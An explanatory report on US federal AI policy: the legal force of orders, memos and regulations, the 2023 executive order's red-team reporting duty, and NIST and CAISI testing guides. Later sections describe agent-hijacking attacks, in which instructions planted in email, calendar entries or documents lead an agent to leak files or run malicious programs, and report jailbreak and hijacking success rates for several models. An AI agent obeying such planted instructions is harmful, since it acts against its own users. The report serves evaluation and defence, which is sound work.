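# US federal policy on red-teaming, robustness testing and disclosure of AI decisions

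## What makes a federal statement about AI binding?

US federal policy on AI testing and disclosure consists of statements in which presidents, agencies and Congress ask, advise or require people to look for flaws in AI systems before relying on them, and to tell others how those systems are used in decisions. These statements appear in speeches, promises that companies made at the White House, technical manuals, presidential orders, terms of purchase, regulations and acts of Congress. The wording is often much the same across these forms, but the legal force varies enormously, so a reader has to know what kind of document a statement appears in to know what it requires. A company that builds AI models (the trained programs behind chatbots and similar tools) can ignore a speech without legal penalty, but breaking a regulation can bring a fine.

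### The vocabulary of testing and disclosure

Red-teaming is structured testing in which people or programs try to make an AI system fail or misbehave, so that its makers can fix the flaws. For example, a bank might pay someone to try to get its customer-service chatbot to reveal a stranger's balance. The name comes from military exercises, where a "red team" plays the enemy. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (the 2023 order), printed in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), similarly defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

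Robustness is how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, changed or hostile. Car software that still recognises a stop sign under snow or with a sticker across it is robust in that respect. Reliability is how consistently a system does its job over time under expected conditions. Reliable software for reading handwritten postcodes reads them as well in December as in June. A system can have one quality without the other. The car's software might read every clean sign correctly for years and then fail the first time someone puts tape on one. Red-teaming mostly finds failures of robustness, and repeated measurement is a better way to assess reliability.

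Disclosure can cover three separate things. The first is that AI is in use, as when callers hear at the start of a call that the voice on the line is a machine. The second is how the developer tested the system, as when a company selling software that reads X-rays gives a hospital the error rates from its trials. The third is why the system decided as it did, as when a lender tells a rejected applicant that they had too much existing debt. A duty to disclose one does not create a duty to disclose the others. A lender can explain a refusal without mentioning software, and a developer can give its red-teaming results to a government laboratory without making them public.

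### The forms a federal statement can take

The least binding statements are speeches and plans, in which an administration announces what it wants. One example is the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which a White House *Fact Sheet* (2025) on a later science programme describes as a "policy agenda" with "recommended policies". A company's pledge is a little firmer because the company has made a public promise, but breaking a promise to the White House does not in itself break any law. Technical guides come next, most of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department body that writes voluntary technical standards. They are followed by agency guidance, meaning an agency's published advice or its reading of a law.

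An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. A memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, also instructs agencies, usually with deadlines and details that an order leaves out. A contract term binds a company that chose to sell to the government. A statute is an act of Congress. A regulation is a rule that an agency makes under a statute, normally after public comment, and it applies to everyone within its scope, whether or not they sell to the government.

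This ranking is rough. Legally, an executive order outranks an OMB memo because OMB works for the president. The memo ranks higher here because it gives agency staff specific tasks and because OMB also reviews agencies' budget requests.

One document can also make another binding. A NIST guide, for example, is voluntary until a contract requires the seller to follow it. Conversely, a binding order can produce a document that binds nobody. President Trump's order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) gave officials 180 days to prepare the AI Action Plan. They had to write the plan, but its recommendations created no legal duty for anyone.

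### Four questions

Four questions do most of the work of telling these documents apart:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. Is the verb "shall" or "should"?
3. What follows from a breach, and who can enforce it?
4. How easily can someone withdraw it?

In legal drafting, "shall" normally creates a duty and "should" gives advice. But "shall" binds only its grammatical subject, so the first two questions are best asked together. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (the June 2026 order), printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), states that several departments "shall" design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their most advanced models before release. The departments must therefore design the framework, but developers are only invited to use it. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "subject to the availability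 of appropriations" also leave an official some room to do less.

### One sentence in six documents

The sentence "models must be red-teamed before release" does not specify who has to do the red-teaming or what happens if nobody does. The rest of the document has to specify both.

A president's call for AI testing in a speech binds nobody. A developer could release an untested model afterward without breaking any rule, and the president could drop the idea without signing anything. The speech may still have effects, because agency heads want to know the president's priorities and companies try to anticipate future policy.

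In a NIST guide the verb would probably be "should". Even a "must" would bind only those who want to claim they follow the guide. NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice, and it can change the advice by publishing a new version. But a guide can settle what counts as red-teaming, and the people who draft contracts and regulations need that definition.

#### In an executive order

An executive order requiring red-teaming would oblige federal agencies to red-team the models they build or release, but it would ordinarily place no obligation on private developers. The Congressional Research Service (2001), the research arm of Congress, quotes a 1957 study in which a House committee's staff explained that executive orders govern officials and agencies, and that the president has no authority over private citizens except where the Constitution or a statute grants it.

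The classic test of presidential orders came in 1952, during the Korean War, when President Truman ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert a strike. The steel companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them, finding that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). Courts still use the framework from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Under it, the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent (Jackson's "zone of twilight"), and weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress. An order telling private companies to red-team their models would be on firm ground only if Congress had authorised it, and otherwise its legality would be uncertain at best.

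A statute can give the president power over companies that he otherwise lacks. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require companies to give national-defence contracts priority, and can allocate materials. Trump invoked the act in April 2020 to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic, and Biden relied on it for the 2023 order's demands on AI developers. However, the president's power extends only as far as the statute allows. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against tariffs that Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency-powers law. The Court reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The tariffs had stayed in force until then because the lower courts had put their own rulings on hold. A president can therefore put heavy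 pressure on companies for a while, even with an order of doubtful legality.

Modern executive orders usually end with a clause saying that the order does not "create any right or benefit" enforceable in court against the government. In the June 2026 order, it is section 5(c). The clause keeps outsiders from suing on the order itself. For example, if an agency released a model without the red-teaming that an order required, a person harmed by the model could not win in court by showing that the agency had disobeyed the president.

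The clause does not protect an agency that breaks a statute. Richards notes that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make rules, but people can challenge what an agency does to carry out an order, and a court can set the action aside if it conflicts with a statute. Outsiders can therefore sue to stop an agency that breaks the law in carrying out an order, but they cannot use the order to make a reluctant agency obey. That is left to the president, who can pressure or replace the officials responsible.

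A president can revoke an executive order with a single signature. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice that employees need not join a union. Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush undid the revocation in 2001, and Obama reversed that in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Trump rescinded the 2023 order on AI on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. Revocation can also affect what agencies have already done under an order. Within days, Trump told officials to review agencies' actions under the 2023 order.

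#### In an OMB memo or a contract

An Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo would also bind only agencies, but more tightly. OMB could name the official responsible, set a deadline, and tell the agency to stop using any system that missed it. M-25-21, the current memo on agencies' own use of AI, is similar. Outsiders generally cannot sue to enforce a memo either, and OMB can replace one memo with another at any time.

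A federal statement about AI binds a company when it is written into a contract the company signs. If the Department of Energy buys a model under a contract that requires red-teaming and the seller skips the tests, the department can reject the model, withhold payment or end the contract. Other users of the model do not have these remedies because they are not parties to the contract. The seller cannot drop the clause on its own, but the department can waive it or leave it out of the next contract.

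Presidents find contracts attractive because contract terms can reach private workplaces without a new statute, as they did under the union-notice order. But in 1996 a federal appeals court struck down an order that barred the government from contracting with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers, because the order conflicted with federal labour law.

#### In a regulation, and why guidance is weaker

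A regulation would bind every developer within its scope. The agency would first need a statute that gave it power over the release of AI models. It would then have to follow the three steps that the U.S. Supreme Court describes in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015). It must publish a notice of the proposed rule, take public comments and consider and answer the significant ones, and issue the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose. The resulting rule has the "force and effect of law", so a developer that released an untested model would face whatever penalties the statute provides. The agency would have to go through the same procedure to repeal the rule, which makes a regulation much harder to withdraw than an order. If Congress put the requirement in a statute instead, repealing it would take another act of Congress.

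The same agency could publish the same sentence as guidance without notice and comment, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts "interpretative rules", in which an agency explains how it reads the law. *Perez* shows how freely agencies can use the exemption. In letters issued in 1999 and 2001, the Labor Department took the view that mortgage-loan officers were entitled to overtime pay. It reversed that view in 2006, then switched back in 2010 without asking for comment, and a trade association of lenders sued.

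The lenders had precedent on their side, since the federal appeals court in Washington had required agencies since 1997 to seek comment before changing a settled interpretation. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* (2015), traces that rule to a worry that agencies would otherwise change their regulations under the guise of interpreting them. The worry seems reasonable, given how the Labor Department had behaved. The Supreme Court rejected the rule anyway, reasoning that Congress decides which procedures agencies must follow and had exempted interpretations from the comment requirement. An agency may therefore revise its guidance as easily as it issued it, but guidance lacks the force of law.

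Suppose a regulator announced that it interprets an existing safety statute as requiring developers to red-team their models before release. It could not penalise a company just for ignoring the announcement. It would have to show that the company had violated the statute, and a court might interpret the statute differently. A cautious company would probably still do the testing, because the regulator would be likely to pursue companies that didn't.

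### "Super Intelligence"

Since 29 September 2026, Executive Order 14434 has directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes only the name. SI has the definition that Congress gave AI, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, points out that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their old wording unless amended. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

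Like other orders of its kind, this one applies only to the executive branch. California's governor told state agencies to keep using the old term, "AI". Compliance is uneven even within the federal government. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) found that officials were mostly following the order in early December, but both terms still appeared on State and Energy Department pages. This report uses "AI", even when discussing documents that say "SI".

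## What did the 2023 executive order require, and what is left of it?

President Biden signed the executive order on 30 October 2023. Nearly all of it assigned tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also required private developers of the largest AI models to give the government the results of their red-team tests. That requirement lasted about a year, while some of the guides and offices that agencies created under the order still exist.

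### Red-teaming in the order

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines red-teaming as a "structured testing effort", usually done by dedicated teams that use "adversarial methods" to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations of the system and ways to misuse it. The definition covers both a tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent and one who checks whether a hiring tool gives women lower scores.

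Under the definition, testers "often" work with the developer and do not have to be independent of it. The definition also sets no minimum number of attempts, so an afternoon of testing by the developer's own staff could qualify.

Biden left the details to NIST, which had 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for developers who wanted to run such tests. NIST also had to write two companion guides on generative AI (AI that produces content such as text and images), one for its general AI risk framework and one for its secure software guide. The Energy Department had the same deadline to plan tools for checking whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

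NIST's guidelines were voluntary, but the order set out how some federal guidance could become binding. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure. White House officials then had 240 days to coordinate steps towards making all or part of those guidelines mandatory. On schedule, that period would have ended just before Christmas 2024, four weeks before Biden left office.

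### How section 4.2 reached private companies

A president needs a statute to command private companies, as the steel seizure case showed. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War. Three of the Act's seven original titles remain in force. Title I gives the president powers over contracts and materials, and Title III provides funding for new production capacity. Title VII contains various other provisions, including section 705, which lets the president collect information.

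The legal chain from Congress to the companies had four links:

1. In section 705, Congress let the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", as needed to administer the Act. The section also covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.
2. A 2012 executive order passed this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office that also runs export controls.
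3. Section 4.2 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers.
4. On 26 January 2024, two days before that deadline, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies that it had identified as building or planning such models.

Anyone who wilfully refuses a demand under section 705 risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Companies had to describe their training activities and how they secured them. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) and how the weights were protected. Finally, they had to share red-team results and any steps they had taken to fix the problems. Because NIST's guidelines were still months away, the order listed interim topics for the results: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the model's ability to affect real or virtual events by using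 software and other tools, and its ability to copy itself.

Section 4.2 required developers to share the results of their red-teaming with the government, but it did not require them to run any tests. Several leading developers had already promised the White House in 2023 that they would red-team their models. The order set no pass mark and gave the Commerce Department no power to delay a release, so a developer could have reported alarming results and still launched the model.

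#### The threshold of 10^26 operations

The duty applied to what the order called "dual-use foundation models". To qualify, a model had to be broadly useful and have at least tens of billions of parameters (adjustable numbers). It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such use.

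A developer can't be sure before training whether a model will fit that description. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the order therefore relied on the amount of computing used in training, which a company can calculate in advance. The threshold was 10^26 operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, it was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

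Owners of large computing clusters also had to report them if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second and had fast enough connections. At that speed, a cluster would reach the general threshold for models, 10^26 operations, in 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs would take longer because they fall well short of theoretical speed.

Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as companies that would have to report on future models. Nearly a year later, BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and noted that the threshold for models was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

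In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, questioned the reliance on computing thresholds. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing, so the amount used to train a model is an unreliable measure of what it can do. The advantage of a threshold is that a company can tell before training begins whether its model will exceed it.

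### The quarterly rule of September 2024

The January survey was a one-time exercise. On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024). A company planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations within the next six months would have to notify BIS by email, with quarterly deadlines in mid-January, April, July and October. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify a complete one. A company that stopped such work would still have to confirm each quarter, for seven quarters, that it had nothing to report.

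BIS also moved biological models to a separate survey and raised the connection-speed threshold for reporting a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. This multiply-and-add step makes up most of the work of training a model, so a company that counted it as one operation could have done almost twice as much training before reporting.

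The proposal went beyond the order on one point. BIS wrote that section 4.2 mandated reports on a fourth subject, "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of models, but the order lists only three. BIS could also have asked questions beyond the listed topics.

Companies disclosed all of this only to the government. The Act forbids officials to publish what companies submit unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. Outsiders therefore can't check how fully companies answered the January survey or how their models performed.

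### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

No court ruled on whether the Act authorized the reporting duty. The disagreement is mostly about how closely the duty must be linked to national defence.

In the proposed rule, BIS noted that the Act defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. It argued that because makers of military vehicles, satellites and security software already use AI, the government needs to know which advanced models American companies are building and whether defence manufacturers can rely on them. It said the government needs test results because an unreliable model in a weapon could kill people, and security details because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model. It added that the government must prepare for adversaries who use advanced models to develop weapons.

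Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, makes the fullest case against the order's use of the Defense Production Act. Section 705 lets the president collect information to administer the Act, and Mehra argues that such collection must therefore serve the Act's purpose of keeping critical goods available for defence. Earlier presidents used the Act to meet tangible needs such as minerals, ventilators and vaccines, whereas AI was not in short supply. Mehra also thought the order's stated aims, which included labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination, were too far from defence.

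Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political significance unless the statute is clear.

Mehra's argument from the order's aims is weaker than it first appears. The aims Mehra quotes come from the opening sections, which introduce the whole order. Section 4.2 itself refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and its interim topics included biological weapons and hacking. Mehra also accepts that courts would probably defer to a president who made AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, which is close to what section 4.2 did. As for economic significance, BIS estimated that the paperwork would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. Even several times that would be small for businesses of this size.

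The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a July 2024 legal survey, found the popular objections to the order's use of the Defense Production Act "legally dubious". One was that the Act is about production, not restriction, and the other was that AI is not a national emergency. But the Institute was uneasy about requiring companies to report on an "ongoing basis". Past surveys by the Bureau of Industry and Security had each described an industry at one point in time, and the last one on AI dated from 1994. When Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of people in business.

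On these arguments, a single survey about weapons and hacking risks was probably lawful, since it closely resembled what BIS had done for decades. The permanent quarterly system would have been easier to challenge in court. According to the Institute, nobody had sued by July 2024, and the revocation six months later left little to sue over.

In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the AI developer Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that Hegseth was probably relying on Title I, which is far more coercive than the reporting power that Republicans had criticised Biden for using. Rozenshtein writes that Biden's precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act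 doesn't cover AI at all, but it doesn't make every demand lawful.

Three months later, when the Trump administration was considering a review system for new models, Ball and Frazier (2026) concluded in *Kicking the Tires* that the Act was an unlikely basis for compulsory vetting. They read the information power as a minor one, meant for finding weak points in supply chains. But they argued mainly against using the Act to make companies hand over the models themselves, which is a bigger demand than a report on tests a company has already run.

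### Revocation and review

Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies no longer had to carry out its instructions, but the revocation did not automatically cancel the memos and guides they had already issued.

Three days later, Trump's Executive Order 14179 directed his advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under the old order and identify whatever conflicted with a new policy of American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that took time, they were to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed in the meantime. This led to case-by-case decisions, with three different outcomes for the old order's products.

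The reporting duty ended with the order, and BIS never finalized its quarterly reporting rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), but its summary is based on a November 2024 copy. Ball and Frazier provide better evidence. In May 2026, they described the leading developers as giving the government access to their models voluntarily, and they were looking for a legal basis for anything stronger.

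Executive Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise two memos, M-24-10 on agencies' own use of AI and M-24-18 on buying it. OMB replaced them in April 2025 with M-25-21 and M-25-22. The AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up inside NIST to do much of the 2023 order's testing work, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It still tests advanced models, with their developers' agreement.

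**Still in use.** NIST's technical products have lasted best:

- the *Generative AI Profile* (NIST AI 600-1), the companion to its risk framework
- *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A)
- *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which reached a second draft in January 2025
- Dioptra, free software for testing how models hold up under attack

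### How long duties created by an order last

The reporting duty, which required the most of companies, was one of the shortest-lived parts of the 2023 order. It lasted 360 days, from the survey to the revocation. The guides survived partly because they are not binding, so a new administration had little reason to hurry to remove them.

A final regulation would have outlasted the order, because the Trump administration would have needed another rulemaking to repeal it. But BIS took more than ten months to propose its rule, and the comment period closed on 11 October 2024, just over three months before Trump took office. Even if BIS had finished in time, officials could have weakened the rule at once by sending companies only a few perfunctory questions.

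The revocation also left section 705 of the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could order the same reports again if the section is still in force. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* does not list section 705 among the few permanent provisions. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. In December 2025 Congress extended it to 30 September 2026. Congress has probably renewed it again since then, because in late October 2026 Trump was still planning to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

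Some critics want Congress to narrow the Defense Production Act before renewing it for longer. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* calls for "targeted reforms" and cites Biden's use of the Act for AI as one of its main examples.

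## How do federal technical documents say AI should be red-teamed and tested?

Most of the guides that remained after the 2023 order was revoked come from NIST and from CAISI, its centre for testing advanced models. They explain how to plan a test, which attacks to expect and how to report the results. Several are still drafts, and all are voluntary unless a contract, regulation or statute requires their use.

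By November 2026 NIST was calling CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's newest drafts have numbers beginning "SP 2400" instead of the older "AI 100" or "AI 800". The evaluations described below came out under the name CAISI.

### What each guide covers

The broadest guide is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It has four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out what could go wrong, and for whom), measure, and manage (act on the results). Under the Measure function, an organisation should choose metrics for its most important risks, test the system in conditions like those in which people will use it, and record which risks it could not measure. The framework sets no pass mark, so each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. *Super intelligence* (2017), a NIST topic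 page last revised in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

The *Generative AI Profile* (AI 600-1), from July 2024, applies the framework to twelve risks of systems that produce text and images. These risks include confident false statements, leaks of private data and help with building weapons. The profile also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a model's results on exams written for people. A model that passes the bar exam may still invent a court case when a lawyer asks it for precedents.

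NIST classifies attacks on AI systems in a taxonomy called AI 100-2. The current final edition, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when they happen, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Someone who can corrupt a model's training data poses a different threat from someone who can only type into the finished chatbot, and testers learn little about one threat by testing against the other. On 9 November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on agents, AI systems that take actions with software tools. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.

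A separate guide, AI 800-1, covers deliberate misuse. Its second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), asks developers to describe who might misuse a model and for what, then estimate how much the model would add to what those people could already do. For example, a model that corrects a failed experiment could add far more than one that repeats a textbook's account of a toxin.

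AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer gives and marks. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first draft until 31 March 2026, on the grounds that consistent practices were only starting to emerge. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the scores.

Red-teaming is harder to standardise than benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so results are easy to compare, whereas a red team changes its approach whenever an attempt fails, as a real attacker would. NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, excludes red-teaming from its scope. CAISI's reports on its own red-teaming exercises are the most detailed federal accounts of how to do it.

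### One exercise, from scope to retest

A hospital that plans to give its staff an AI agent to read their email, manage their calendars and open shared documents might worry about agent hijacking. In this attack, someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, causing it to do something its user never asked for.

The hospital first records which version of the model it is testing, which tools the agent can use and which safeguards are in place. The safeguards can change the result. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, evaluators turned off the American models' outer filters to test what the models could do, and turned them on to test what the models would refuse.

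The taxonomy's categories can help the hospital with the next step, defining the threat. The likely attacker is an outsider who wants patient records and can send email but can't alter the model. The hospital should turn this threat into events that a tester can observe, such as "the agent sends a patient's file to an outside address", because two testers might disagree about whether an agent behaved "unsafely" but can check whether it sent the file.

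The *Generative AI Profile* describes red teams made up of experts, members of the public, a mix of the two, or people working with AI tools. A nurse would know fewer attacks than a security specialist but would know which messages staff open without thinking. Unlike the 2023 order's definition of red-teaming, the framework's Measure function also calls for assessors who did not build the system.

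#### How many attempts are enough?

Before looking for tricks an attacker could use, the hospital might check the agent's reliability by giving it 300 ordinary requests, chosen at random from those staff actually make. Suppose it handles all 300 correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 1%, but it can't claim a lower rate with the same confidence.

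The shortcut for calculating the limit is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of tests without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the limit is still 1%, and at 10,000 requests a day, a 1% failure rate could mean 100 mistakes daily. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 clean tests.

The shortcut works only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the 300 requests were really ten requests, each reworded thirty times, the hospital would have closer to ten tests, and ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%.

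Attacks need a different calculation, because an attacker can keep trying and has to succeed only once. Suppose the testers find an attack that works 10% of the time. The chance that it fails 25 times in a row, if the attempts are independent, is 0.9^25, or about 7%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 93%.

A report that gave only the 10% figure would badly understate the danger from someone who can send 25 emails for free. If the hospital's mail system blocked a sender after three suspicious messages, the attacker's chance of success would drop to 1 − 0.9^3, about 27%, without any improvement to the model, though an attacker with many addresses could get round the block.

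#### Scoring, reporting and retesting

A single average is a poor score when some failures are more serious than others. The hospital should count a leaked lunch appointment separately from a leaked medical file, and give a margin of error. In AI 800-3, NIST recommends statistical models that account for differences between questions as well as between AI systems. NIST tried these methods on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, and found that in many cases they measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. They help a reader see whether a score would probably hold up on similar questions not in the test.

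The report should then list the set-up, the number of attempts, the failures of each kind and anything the team didn't test, although none of these guides can require the hospital to publish it.

After the hospital fixes the flaws, the testers repeat the old attacks to see whether the fixes work, then look for new attacks. Good results from the repeated attacks make it easy to skip the search for new ones. Testing should also continue once staff are using the agent, because its model and its users' habits will change. NIST's AI 800-4, based on workshops and a literature review, covers current practices and problems in monitoring AI after release.

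### What CAISI's own tests found

#### Agent hijacking, January 2025

CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, ran a version of the hospital's exercise on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes the test, which used AgentDojo, a free testing framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a messaging app and a bank. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task and came across planted instructions while doing it. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out those instructions.

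The strongest attack already in the framework worked 11% of the time against the model, which had a good reputation for resisting such attacks. A red team from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) then developed new attacks for this model. The team used a random subset of the workspace tasks to develop them and held back other tasks for testing, to measure whether the attacks worked on unfamiliar cases. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had not designed them for those settings.

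The two tests used the same model and differed only in the attackers' effort. A low score against published attacks can therefore be almost useless as a measure of robustness, because the developer may have trained the model to resist those attacks.

CAISI also examined five goals an attacker might have, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by goal. Running a malicious program was very damaging and often succeeded, while stealing files was damaging but rarely worked. When the evaluators tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

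That is a large rise, but smaller than the formula for repeated attempts would give. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, all 25 attempts would fail less than once in a billion times. Probably some attacks nearly always worked and others almost never did, however often the evaluators repeated them. The formula applies to one attack on one target, so it gives the wrong answer when used with an average across attacks.

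The percentages are for a model that is now two years old, so they can't be used to judge current agents. CAISI's next large source of data covered more models and far more attackers.

#### A public competition

The security company Gray Swan invited members of the public to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, and CAISI helped analyse the results with UK AISI and several AI developers. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, at least one attack succeeded against every model.

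That headline result is weaker than it looks, because a model could be very hard to hijack and still be listed as a failure. Spread evenly, 250,000 attempts come to about 19,000 per model. If only one attempt in 5,000 worked, 19,000 independent attempts would still produce at least one success 98% of the time.

The differences between models are more useful to a buyer. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true. A red team with a limited budget might therefore do well to develop its attacks against the most robust model it can get.

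#### DeepSeek

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. The first big study, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It reports that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

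The second finding is more informative because it gives both rates, whereas "twelve times as likely" could mean 60% against 5% or 1.2% against 0.1%. There is also reason to read the announcement with some care, since at the top it quotes the commerce secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", an odd statement for a measurement report.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in spring 2026, has better protection against selective reporting. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, and included tests that are not public. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference may arise because developers choose benchmarks that flatter their models, or because the models have seen some of the public questions in training. CAISI also found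 that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each give or take 28. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

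#### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is the fullest example of CAISI's current methods. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download. CAISI tested it with 31 public hijacking attacks, covering four attacker goals and three routes: email, calendar entries and documents. For each combination, evaluators picked the best attack on one set of scenarios and scored it on another. None of the public attacks worked. The evaluators then used a program that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

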